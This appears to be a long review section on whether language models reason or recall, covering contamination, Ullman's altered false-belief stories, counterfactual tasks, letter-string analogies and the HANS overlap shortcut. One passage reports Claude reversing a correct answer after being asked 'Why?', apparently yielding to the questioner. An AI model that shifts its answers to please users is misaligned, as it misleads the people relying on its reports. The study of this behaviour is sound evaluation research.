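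GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in October 2024, turned GSM8k problems into templates that a program filled with new names and numbers. Models of the time lost accuracy even when only the numbers changed. A program can produce endless variants this way, but Zhang and colleagues object that such tests cover a tiny part of the possible problems, since all variants of a template have the same plot. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop in accuracy need not come from memorization.

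### Grades of novelty

Items with new wording keep the problem but change the names, numbers or phrasing, as GSM-Symbolic did. A right answer rules out word-for-word recall, but the model could still have matched the item to a near copy in its training data and swapped in the new names.

Items with new content put a different situation into a familiar form, as GSM1k did. A model cannot answer them by remembering the particular item, but it may still have learned the form. Fodor calls this task contamination, and reports an estimate that it raised the GPT-3 models' scores by about 20 percentage points on older tests compared with newer ones. It matters more for false-belief tests than for arithmetic, because the form of an ordinary false-belief story is enough to determine the answer, which is not true of a word problem.

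Items with new structure change the relation between the story and the answer, so that the familiar form leads to the wrong answer. Examples include the story in which Sally watches through the window and counterfactual tasks, which change a rule of a familiar puzzle. A right answer is evidence that the model did not rely on the memorized form or on any shortcut that would still give the old answer.

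Answer keys become less certain as items depart further from established tests. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) asked what a character would do next, rather than what the character believes, in 200 simulated scenes that mostly used material they had written themselves. In one scene, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the right action is to say that the window won't open. If both people know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window opens in spite of the handle, but many people might hear it as a request to try. GPT-4o-mini, which they tested in November 2024, often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs, but some of these errors may be similar disagreements with the answer key.

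An unsolved problem is the most novel item of all, because nobody has an answer that the training data could contain.

### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations

The longest-running dispute about new items concerns false beliefs. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used 40 stories that a research assistant had written in August 2021 without knowing the hypothesis. Half were about an object that someone moves, and half used another classic test, unexpected contents. In one story of the second kind, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside. The model completes a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of".

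In February 2023, Kosinski posted the first preprint of a study and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. In an early version of the study, the GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. The stories in the tasks had new content but a familiar structure. The character was wrong in all of them, so a model could succeed by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong.

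Ullman (2023) responded the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which changed two of the stories in four ways that should alter the character's belief. In the four versions of the popcorn story, the bag was transparent, Sam could not read, a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, or Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence with "chocolate", with probabilities from 87% to 98%.

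In the other story, John put a cat in a basket and left, and Mark then moved it to a box. Ullman made the containers transparent, put the cat on them instead of in them, or had Mark phone John about the move. GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would look in the basket. Ullman's last change was to ask where Mark thought the cat was. Mark had put it in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket. This failure is the hardest to excuse, because the question requires no knowledge about glass or lines of sight. A model that kept a record of each character's beliefs would have included Mark's belief that the cat was in the box.

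GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag were inconsistent. One answer was that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, but the model's preferred completion of "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating" was "popcorn". Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" for this completion too, and traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Kosinski replied that eight failures on two selected stories were anecdotes and could not show how often the model fails. Ullman had anticipated this objection, arguing that if a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely at 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and report 99% success at multiplication. Which of them is right depends on the claim being tested. A few failures are weak evidence about a model's average score, but a model that uses a general procedure should not fail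 on a whole class of simple cases unless something else about those cases causes the failure.

Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories to make a test of 183 examples. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, it scored 0%.

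The older, weaker model davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two alterations. Poor reasoning about beliefs would not by itself explain why GPT-4 did worse. Its scores make more sense if it had learned the standard story so well that it answered with a false belief whenever the plot was similar. Shapira and colleagues suggest that texts rarely report the obvious, so language models assign a low probability to a story in which nobody is mistaken. They add that training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that Sam cannot read.

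Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people also did worse on the altered versions of these stories, though far better than the models. A fair standard is therefore somewhat below 100%, but ordinary human error cannot explain a score of 0%.

### Stories in which the character is right

Kosinski revised the tasks in June and November 2023 and added controls in which the character's belief is true. Each popcorn-type story came with a version in which Sam looks inside, one in which the label is correct, and one in which a cousin tells her what is in the bag. Stories about moved objects had versions in which the character watches the move, hears about it, or comes back to find that the object has returned to its old place. Kosinski also added a copy of every version with the two objects or places swapped, which made eight stories per task. Each story had one question about the facts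 and one about the belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to pass. Someone guessing between two words would pass about once in 65,000 attempts.

When Kosinski revised the stories, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60%, and with the controls it fell to 20%. On most of the tasks it had seemed to solve, the model had not been distinguishing characters who were wrong from those who were right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, solving 90% of the tasks about contents and 60% of those about moved objects. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), published in *PNAS* that November, reports these results and compares them with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because studies of children rarely require 16 right answers in a row.

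A model could not score 75% on this test by always answering as if the character were wrong. Kosinski also argues that adapting a memorized solution to the controls would require something like theory of mind. But all 20 tasks of each type used the same three controls, so a shortcut like the "watches" rule could pass them. On the popcorn-type tasks, the shortcut would be to repeat the label unless the story describes the character looking inside or hearing otherwise.

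The repeated controls also help explain why GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks but none of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container stories about moved objects. Kosinski's controls include explicit statements that the character looked, watched or was told. In the transparent-container stories, the reader has to infer that John will see the cat as soon as he walks in. Kosinski had raised this possibility about davinci-003, comparing the model to children who fail an intelligence test item because they don't know what a regatta is.

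*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested the idea by rewriting the altered stories to spell out such inferences, for example that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is in it. The models still performed well on these versions. A model that gave the standard answer to anything resembling the standard story would have failed them too, so at least some of the earlier failures came from not working out what the character could see. It is less clear how the models handled the belief itself, because the added sentence also makes the right answer more explicit in the text.

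### Fresh alterations for reasoning models

By 2026 Ullman's altered stories had been online for three years, and any new model might have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each kind of alteration. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that holds toys but is labeled "nike shoes". In another, Jake cannot read and comes to a road sign. They gave the stories to four reasoning models (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) and to Claude with reasoning switched off. A right answer with sound reasoning earned one point. Reasoning that came close earned half a point, as did an answer that the model corrected when asked to explain it.

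The reported scores cover 14 questions. Claude earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without, and the other reasoning models earned 9 or 9.5. All four reasoning models got full marks on the story in which one character phones the other about the move. GPT-3.5 had failed that story in 2023.

Most of the points the reasoning models lost were on the two alterations that GPT-4 had failed completely in 2023. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Every model scored zero on this story. Claude's reasoning summary called it "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. In the other story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium. Only GPT-5 scored above zero, with half a point on each question.

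De Haan and colleagues argue that these two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. The wording of their stories suggests a simpler explanation, since the shoe box story, which the reasoning models mostly got right, includes the words "so you can see what is inside", and the aquarium story has no similar wording. The chest story may also be flawed. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question, but Adu only enters, so someone could reasonably answer that at that moment Adu still expects the flower to be on the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so it is unclear how many would have agreed with the answer key.

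The researchers interpret the overall improvement as greater robustness in finding the right answer, not as a fundamentally new form of reasoning about minds. They rely partly on a 2025 study which found that training models to reason mainly helps them reach answers that the underlying model could already reach in some of its attempts. They also cite a story in which Jake fills a box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, without reasoning, said Jake believes the box contains shoes, then switched to toys when asked "Why?". Its second reply began "You're right to question this!", so it may have treated the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong, much as Clever Hans responded to the questioner's head movements.

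A model can be robust and also use a new procedure. A model that first writes down who saw what uses a different procedure from one that replies at once, even if both can reach the same answers. Whether the underlying model already had the ability is a separate question, which De Haan and colleagues propose to settle by having an underlying model answer each item many times and checking whether any attempt succeeds.

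Some of the benchmark results that they take from another study do not look like robustness. One set of stories, ParaphrasedToMi, includes characters with false beliefs and characters with true ones. At its lowest reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. At its highest effort, it got 99.5% and 28.5%. Its average stayed at 64%, so the extra reasoning made it more inclined to say that the character was wrong but no better at telling the two kinds of story apart. The true-belief score of OpenAI's o1 instead rose with effort, from 37% to 49%, but was still far below its 97% on false beliefs. A test with only false-belief stories would have made both models look nearly perfect.

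### Training away

Ullman declined to publish a program that would generate more altered stories, because developers could train a model on its output until the model passed, without anyone learning what it had acquired. In a footnote, Ullman apologizes to future researchers for making the paper's own examples public. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, later called this problem "training away". Researchers publish a failure, the developer trains the model on similar cases, and the failure disappears even though the model still produces its answers in the same way.

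Training away is a form of contamination that especially affects closed models, because their developers can keep updating them after release. To test a closed model, researchers have to send their items to the company, which could then train on them even if they are never published. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept a few back in case the rest leaked. They also withheld the whole set from publication until June 2025 or until open models reached 95% on it, whichever came first.

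Hu and colleagues point out that writing new items does not solve the problem. A developer who trains a model on many stories about transparent bags will also improve its answers about transparent shoe boxes. De Haan and colleagues' stories were new in wording and content, but each used a kind of alteration that had been public since 2023. The popcorn bag is probably the best known of Ullman's examples, so training on similar stories could explain why the models they tested answered correctly about the shoe box but not the aquarium. The words "so you can see what is inside", which appeared only in the shoe box story, could explain it equally well. Removing those words from the shoe box story and adding them to the aquarium story would help show which explanation is right.

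Hu and colleagues recommend testing publicly downloadable models, because a downloaded copy stays the same. If that copy passes a test with an alteration invented after the model's release, its success cannot be due to training on that alteration.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported that the model had worked on about 4,000. A model can't have memorized the answer to an open problem unless someone had published a solution that everyone else overlooked. These results are therefore far stronger evidence against recall of the answer than success on any newly written story.

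Proofs also rule out most shortcuts, because every step has to follow from earlier ones. Fodor complained in 2025 that FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, requires only a number as the answer, which a model might reach by a clever guess. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check line by line. A model might use a rule based on surface features to choose which theorem to try next, but an invalid step would still fail the check.

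A model may still solve an open problem by recombining known techniques, such as a method from one field and a lemma from another, since its training data contain an enormous number of proofs. Mathematicians often work this way too, and a valid combination uses the structure of the problem. However, a single proof doesn't show that the model's procedure works for similar problems in general, and about nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI's model tried are not among the 372.

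These results are weak evidence about the models in most psychology studies, which are older or smaller. Kosinski's best model was GPT-4 from 2023, and Lombardi and Lenci used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, because it suited their software. A conclusion about one model does not necessarily hold for another, even one from the same company. In the GSM1k results, Mistral's largest model did equally well on old and new arithmetic problems, while its smaller models did better on the old ones, which they might have seen.

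## Familiar puzzles with changed rules: the letter-string analogy dispute

A model can answer newly written items with a procedure that works only under the task's usual rules. For example, it may add well because it has memorized many sums in ordinary decimal numbers. To test for this, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks by changing a condition that most writers take for granted, and called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. In one, lists in a programming language started at position 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting places.

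### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function *f*_w, which gives an output for each input *x* under a set of conditions *w*. Newly written items change *x*, while a counterfactual task changes *w* and keeps the general procedure the same. If the task is about equally hard under the usual and changed conditions, a fall in accuracy shows how much the model's procedure depends on the usual conditions.

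Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, 7 and 5 make one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3, and the answer is 63. Someone who knows how to carry has to change one number in the procedure, but having memorized that 27 + 35 is 62 doesn't help.

A model could also fail because it kept adding in base 10 despite the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. After 28 comes 30, whereas in base 10 it would be 29. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly. When it added two-digit numbers without working step by step, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. Working step by step raised the base 9 score to 38.6%.

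GPT-4 could not have got 38.6% of two-digit sums right by guessing, so it must have had some procedure that took the base into account. But it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer in texts. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base 9 score to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. GPT-4 did worse at chess. It judged whether a four-move opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy on the normal board but only 53.6% with the pieces swapped, where guessing would score 50%, even though it could say without error where the swapped pieces stood.

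Some of the changed tasks may simply be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues did not test people, though they expected people to manage the changed versions given enough time. Studies in a dispute about analogies, which began about the same time, did test people.

### GPT-3 and the letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require almost no background knowledge. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer i j k e also fits the example, under the more literal rule "replace the last letter with e".

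In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. In harder puzzles, the solver also had to generalize the rule to a string of a different form, for example from i j k l to i i j j k k l l. GPT-3 did better than the students on average, and the kinds of puzzle that students found hard tended to be hard for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training on these tasks.

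In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string puzzles appear on web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned the form there. They also offered a different explanation for the correlation. If people find complex puzzles hard, they probably publish fewer solutions to them, and a model that imitates published solutions will do worse on those puzzles too. The correlation is therefore poor evidence for a humanlike procedure.

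Hodel and West then shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. The first ten letters were x y l k w b f z t n, the next ten were j r q a h v g m u o, and the last six were p d i c s e. In this alphabet, n follows t and s follows c, so if b f z t changes to b f z n, p d i c should change to p d i s. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet answers p d i d, so this is a conflict item. Hodel and West also widened the steps from one letter to two. The 121 students they tested did about as well on these puzzles as on the ordinary ones, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds.

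GPT-3 still performed well on the other two kinds of problem, sorting and removing a repeated letter. Hodel and West point out that neither requires a letter that is not already in the string. Removing a repeated letter also does not require knowing the order of the alphabet, so shuffling the alphabet does not affect the solution.

### More alphabets, more people

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They made 28 shuffled alphabets, seven each with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and several more made of symbols instead of letters. They recruited 263 people online, gave each 14 puzzles, and tested three GPT models on the same kinds of puzzle. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

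| | No generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

Symbol alphabets are missing from the last two columns and from GPT-3's score in the column for one generalization.

The simplest puzzles are the most informative. People solved them about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled alphabets and worst with symbols. The puzzles with three generalizations reveal little, because people and models already did badly on them with the ordinary alphabet, so their scores could not drop much further.

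Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by asking for the letter after or before a given one in each changed alphabet. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 75% of the time when a letter or its neighbor was out of its usual place, so some of its failures on the analogy problems may come from not following the new order.

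Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, a task Webb and colleagues had invented for their original study, so GPT-3 could not have seen it in training. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one number missing. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 blank, the answer is 5, because each row contains the same three digits. In the original matrices, the blank was always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

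| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models did better than people on the original version and worse than people once the blank moved. GPT-4 identified the missing cell in all nine checks, so it had not misunderstood the layout. One possible reason is that a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as its training prepared it to do, but cannot do that for a blank in the middle. Whatever the reason, the procedure that produced the 81% score depended on the position of the blank, which is irrelevant to the pattern in the grid. The original score had looked like especially good evidence of reasoning because the task was new.

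### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. They argued that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to be bad at counting along lists. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure.

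They gave puzzles in Hodel and West's alphabet to 196 people and to a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Without help, GPT-4 solved 21.7%, far fewer than people did. A variant that could write and run code did about as well as people, with no significant difference between them (*P* = 0.92). In the reply's preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had also found no significant difference (*P* = 0.496). Neither result proves that the two were equal. In the preprint, GPT-4 attempted only 120 puzzles with code and solved 70 (58%), so its true accuracy could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower.

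The evidence that code made the difference is strong. When Webb and colleagues told the code-writing variant not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step without code helped somewhat but left it well below people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. In the preprint, GPT-4 failed nine out of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence with a letter two places further on. In those nine, it assumed the step was one place and did not use code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step with code. GPT-4 also did about equally well with a freshly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorized Hodel and West's published puzzles.

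### Errors as evidence

Webb and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet. Applied to h r q a j, this rule gives j r q a h. The rule "swap the second and fourth letters" also fits the example, but its answer, h a q r j, counts as an error. According to the published reply, 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule such as this one, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In the preprint, GPT-4's share was 46%, or 23 of 50 errors.

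The near match is weaker evidence than it looks. In the preprint, 22 of those 23 errors came from sorting puzzles and puzzles about repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. GPT-4 failed all 20 of the repair puzzles. The share of such errors therefore depends heavily on which puzzles a solver gets wrong. The human figure also comes from a different study with different alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell had compared people and models within one study. Alternative rules explained 39% of the human errors they examined, 22% of GPT-4's without code and 6% of GPT-3's. People also found more inventive alternatives, while the models' alternatives were nearly all literal, such as "replace the last letter with e". Some of the models' wrong answers used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which people very rarely did. Those answers are the most direct evidence in the dispute that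 the models relied on familiar material, because difficulty with counting does not explain why a model would give the letter that comes next in the ordinary alphabet.

### Did the puzzles require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell argue that solving these puzzles does not require numbering the letters. For the puzzle about p d i c, a solver only needs to see that n comes right after t and that s comes right after c. GPT-4 could name the next letter without error, so difficulty with counting should not have stopped it from solving the puzzle.

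Their check covers only part of the puzzle, because asking for the letter after c tells the model which relation to use. In the puzzle, the model first has to work out how t and n are related, and Webb and colleagues' question about distances suggests that GPT-4 was very bad at this. When the letters are two places apart, measuring the distance does involve counting, and the reply is convincing. When they are adjacent, seeing that one follows the other is arguably the analogy itself, so a failure there is hard to dismiss as a side issue.

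A study of later models also makes it hard to attribute all the errors to counting. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested models on simple letter-string analogies in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols, and separately asked them which item came one or two places before or after another. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting reply. But Claude 3.5 did well on these questions in all three lists, while its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% in Latin to 62% in Greek and 46% with symbols. GPT-4o found neighbors about as well in Greek as in Latin, yet it solved only 63% of the analogies in Greek, compared with 85% in Latin. The models had to answer within ten tokens, so they couldn't write out any reasoning.

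### What the code changed

When GPT-4 used code, it typically replaced the letters with their positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which turned the problem into a puzzle about ordinary numbers. Counting from 1, b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9, and b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10. Changing 21 22 23 24 in the same way gives 21 22 23 25, which translates back into p d i s.

Wu and colleagues had warned about this way of passing a counterfactual test. Suppose a model has memorized a logic problem about dogs, and a researcher replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises false. The model could change the word back and recall the answer without reasoning about headphones. Lewis and Mitchell add that arithmetic on letter positions goes against the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter designed to avoid such knowledge.

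Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is close to what analogy is for. They have a good point, because numbering the letters is a general procedure for finding successors in any alphabet that the prompt lists, even if few people would use it. GPT-4 also used this method without being told to. It would be unfair to call that recitation just because the last step is easy.

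The experiment does not establish that GPT-4 without code could already reason by analogy and was held back only by counting. The code measured distances between letters, but it also replaced an unfamiliar sequence with familiar numbers. A tool that reported only how far apart two letters are would remove the counting but leave the alphabet unfamiliar. If GPT-4 with that tool matched people, the counting reply would be right about the model without code. If it still fell short, its success with code would be partly due to the familiarity of numbers.

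### Replication and newer models

The version of GPT-3 behind the original claim was no longer available by the time Lewis and Mitchell tested the digit matrices, which makes it valuable to repeat the work with a model that anyone can download. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) did this with Mixtral-8x7B in a replication that shares the original's title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They confirmed the reported effects for digit matrices and for a task about analogous stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings. Because they used the original puzzles, their results do not show what happens when the rules change.

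GPT-4's scores from 2023 and 2024 are also a poor guide to current models. Reasoning models can work through the alphabet before answering and can often run code, so they should have much less trouble finding their place in a list of 26 letters. Small models can still struggle with these puzzles, even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which mainly examines the internal workings of two small open models, found that they largely solved next-letter puzzles after two examples but had more trouble with previous-letter puzzles.

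Recent work on other tasks suggests that familiar material still misleads models, though less than it used to. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in databases so that the correct answer contradicted what models had learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini did no worse on questions that required looking up one entry, but its score fell by about 10 percentage points on questions that required more steps and by 19 points on the most complex ones. Because these tests changed facts rather than rules, a model could fail them by recalling one wrong fact in otherwise sound reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) changed mathematical or logical rules and describes fine-tuned models that read the altered rule but applied the usual one. Its examples were chosen because they were failures, so they cannot show how often this happens.

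On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids, OpenAI's o3-preview exceeded human accuracy. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked whether models that do well on such puzzles use the intended abstractions. They had models state their rules, then evaluated both the rules and the answers. A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, but a correct grid paired with a wrong rule suggests that the model may not have used the intended abstraction, which accuracy alone would not show.

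### Reading a drop

A drop in accuracy is evidence against every procedure that the change should not affect, including general reasoning. In the simplest digit matrices, each symbol occurs three times in the full grid, so a solver can fill the blank, wherever it is, with the symbol that occurs only twice. The drop in the models' accuracy when the blank moved is therefore evidence against this shortcut as well as against general reasoning.

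The drop does not show which part of the procedure failed. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the models' trouble with new alphabets to difficulty retrieving relevant knowledge, forming an abstraction and redescribing the problem. Webb and colleagues attribute it to difficulty counting. The scores fit all of these explanations, and separate tests of each part are needed to distinguish them. A drop also does not show that a model lacks the general procedure altogether, since GPT-4 still scored 38.6% in base 9.

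If accuracy does not drop when a task is changed, the model's success did not depend on what was changed. GPT-4 solved digit matrices about as well with symbols as with digits, so it was not relying on knowledge about numbers in those puzzles. It could still have been counting how often each item occurred, a shortcut that works equally well with digits and symbols. The shortcut fails on puzzles in which the numbers rise along a row, but Lewis and Mitchell had to leave those out because symbols have no natural order. A model may also do well on a changed task because the change is common in its training data, as base 8 probably is.

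Researchers need a human comparison group because a changed task may be harder for everyone. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct answers in the story task so that they no longer resembled the original story sentence by sentence. Accuracy fell from 86% to 72% for GPT-4 and from 78% to 70% for people. With only 18 stories, the difference between those drops could be chance, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 relies more on surface similarity than people do. In the same task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the right story came first and 72% of the time when it came second. People scored 78% either way, so their results give no reason to think that the order makes the task harder.

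Two versions of a puzzle on which people score equally well may not be equally hard for a model. A person can look at a printed alphabet to see what follows t, but a model may find that step difficult, so models need their own comprehension checks. Hodel and West also warn against treating a score below the human level as proof that a model cannot reason. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but that would not show that children cannot draw analogies. The change in each group's score is more informative than its level. In Stevenson and colleagues' study, children aged seven to nine solved 62% of the Latin-alphabet puzzles and 67% of those with invented symbols, while GPT-4o's score fell from 85% to 48%.

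## Tests designed to expose a specific shortcut

A drop in accuracy on a changed task suggests that a model relied on something the change disturbed, but does not identify what. Researchers can learn more by naming a suspected shortcut in advance and predicting which answers it would produce. They can then write conflict items, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or they can delete the information that the intended solution needs and leave the suspected cue in place. If the model still does well without that information, it must be using what is left. Pfungst did the reverse with Clever Hans when he removed the cue and left the question.

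### The word-overlap rule

Much of this work uses natural language inference, a task where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, a widely used dataset, has nearly 400,000 training examples. In one, the premise is "You outwitted me", the hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me", and the answer is "contradiction".

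McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. The training data made this shortcut likely. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which the rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with one more simple rule.

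Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items that a program generated from 30 sentence patterns. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer on half of them. They tested four models, including BERT, which was one of the best language models of the time and scored about 84% on MNLI. All four were nearly always correct on items where the rule works, but most scores were below 10% on the rest, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

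A score of 0% is more informative here than 50% would be. A model that could not follow the grammar might guess and score about 50%, but to get everything wrong it has to give the same wrong answer every time, as the overlap rule predicts. However, the rule gives the answer "entailment" for every HANS item, so a model that labeled any pair of short, simple sentences "entailment" would get the same scores. Another group had avoided this problem in 2018 by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. That group also found evidence of the overlap rule.

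HANS was harder than MNLI for people too. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

In an example of training away, McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like the test items, and most of the models did very well on HANS. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers left some sentence patterns out of the extra training. BERT handled several of the missing patterns, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. The correct answer for every passive in its extra training had been "not entailment", so it had probably learned a new shortcut about passives.

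### One hundred copies of BERT

Those results came from one trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained network and the same data each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small component that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 100 copies.

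| Items | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS items on which word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| Of these, with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% |

On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93% of the MNLI items. Nobody could have told from those answers which copies paid attention to word order, because a copy was about equally likely to score 84% on MNLI whether or not it did.

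These networks exist and anyone can download them, unlike Block's conversation machine and Anderson's rival theories, which were imaginary. They also show a limit to using facts about how a model was made as priors. All 100 copies had the same design and data, but these did not determine which procedure a copy learned.

Even the best copy did only slightly better than guessing on the misleading items as a whole, so none of the copies had mastered the grammar. Some nearly always followed the overlap rule, while others followed it about half the time. But this difference is more than noise in the scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that relied on overlap and those that generalized better in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

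Training against the shortcut does not remove the variation between runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), the most effective method that left BERT's other answers intact raised its average on misleading overlap items from about 10% to 55%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 19 percentage points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar pattern for speech recognition. Six runs of one model had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on the kind of recording they were trained on, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, where the run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst.

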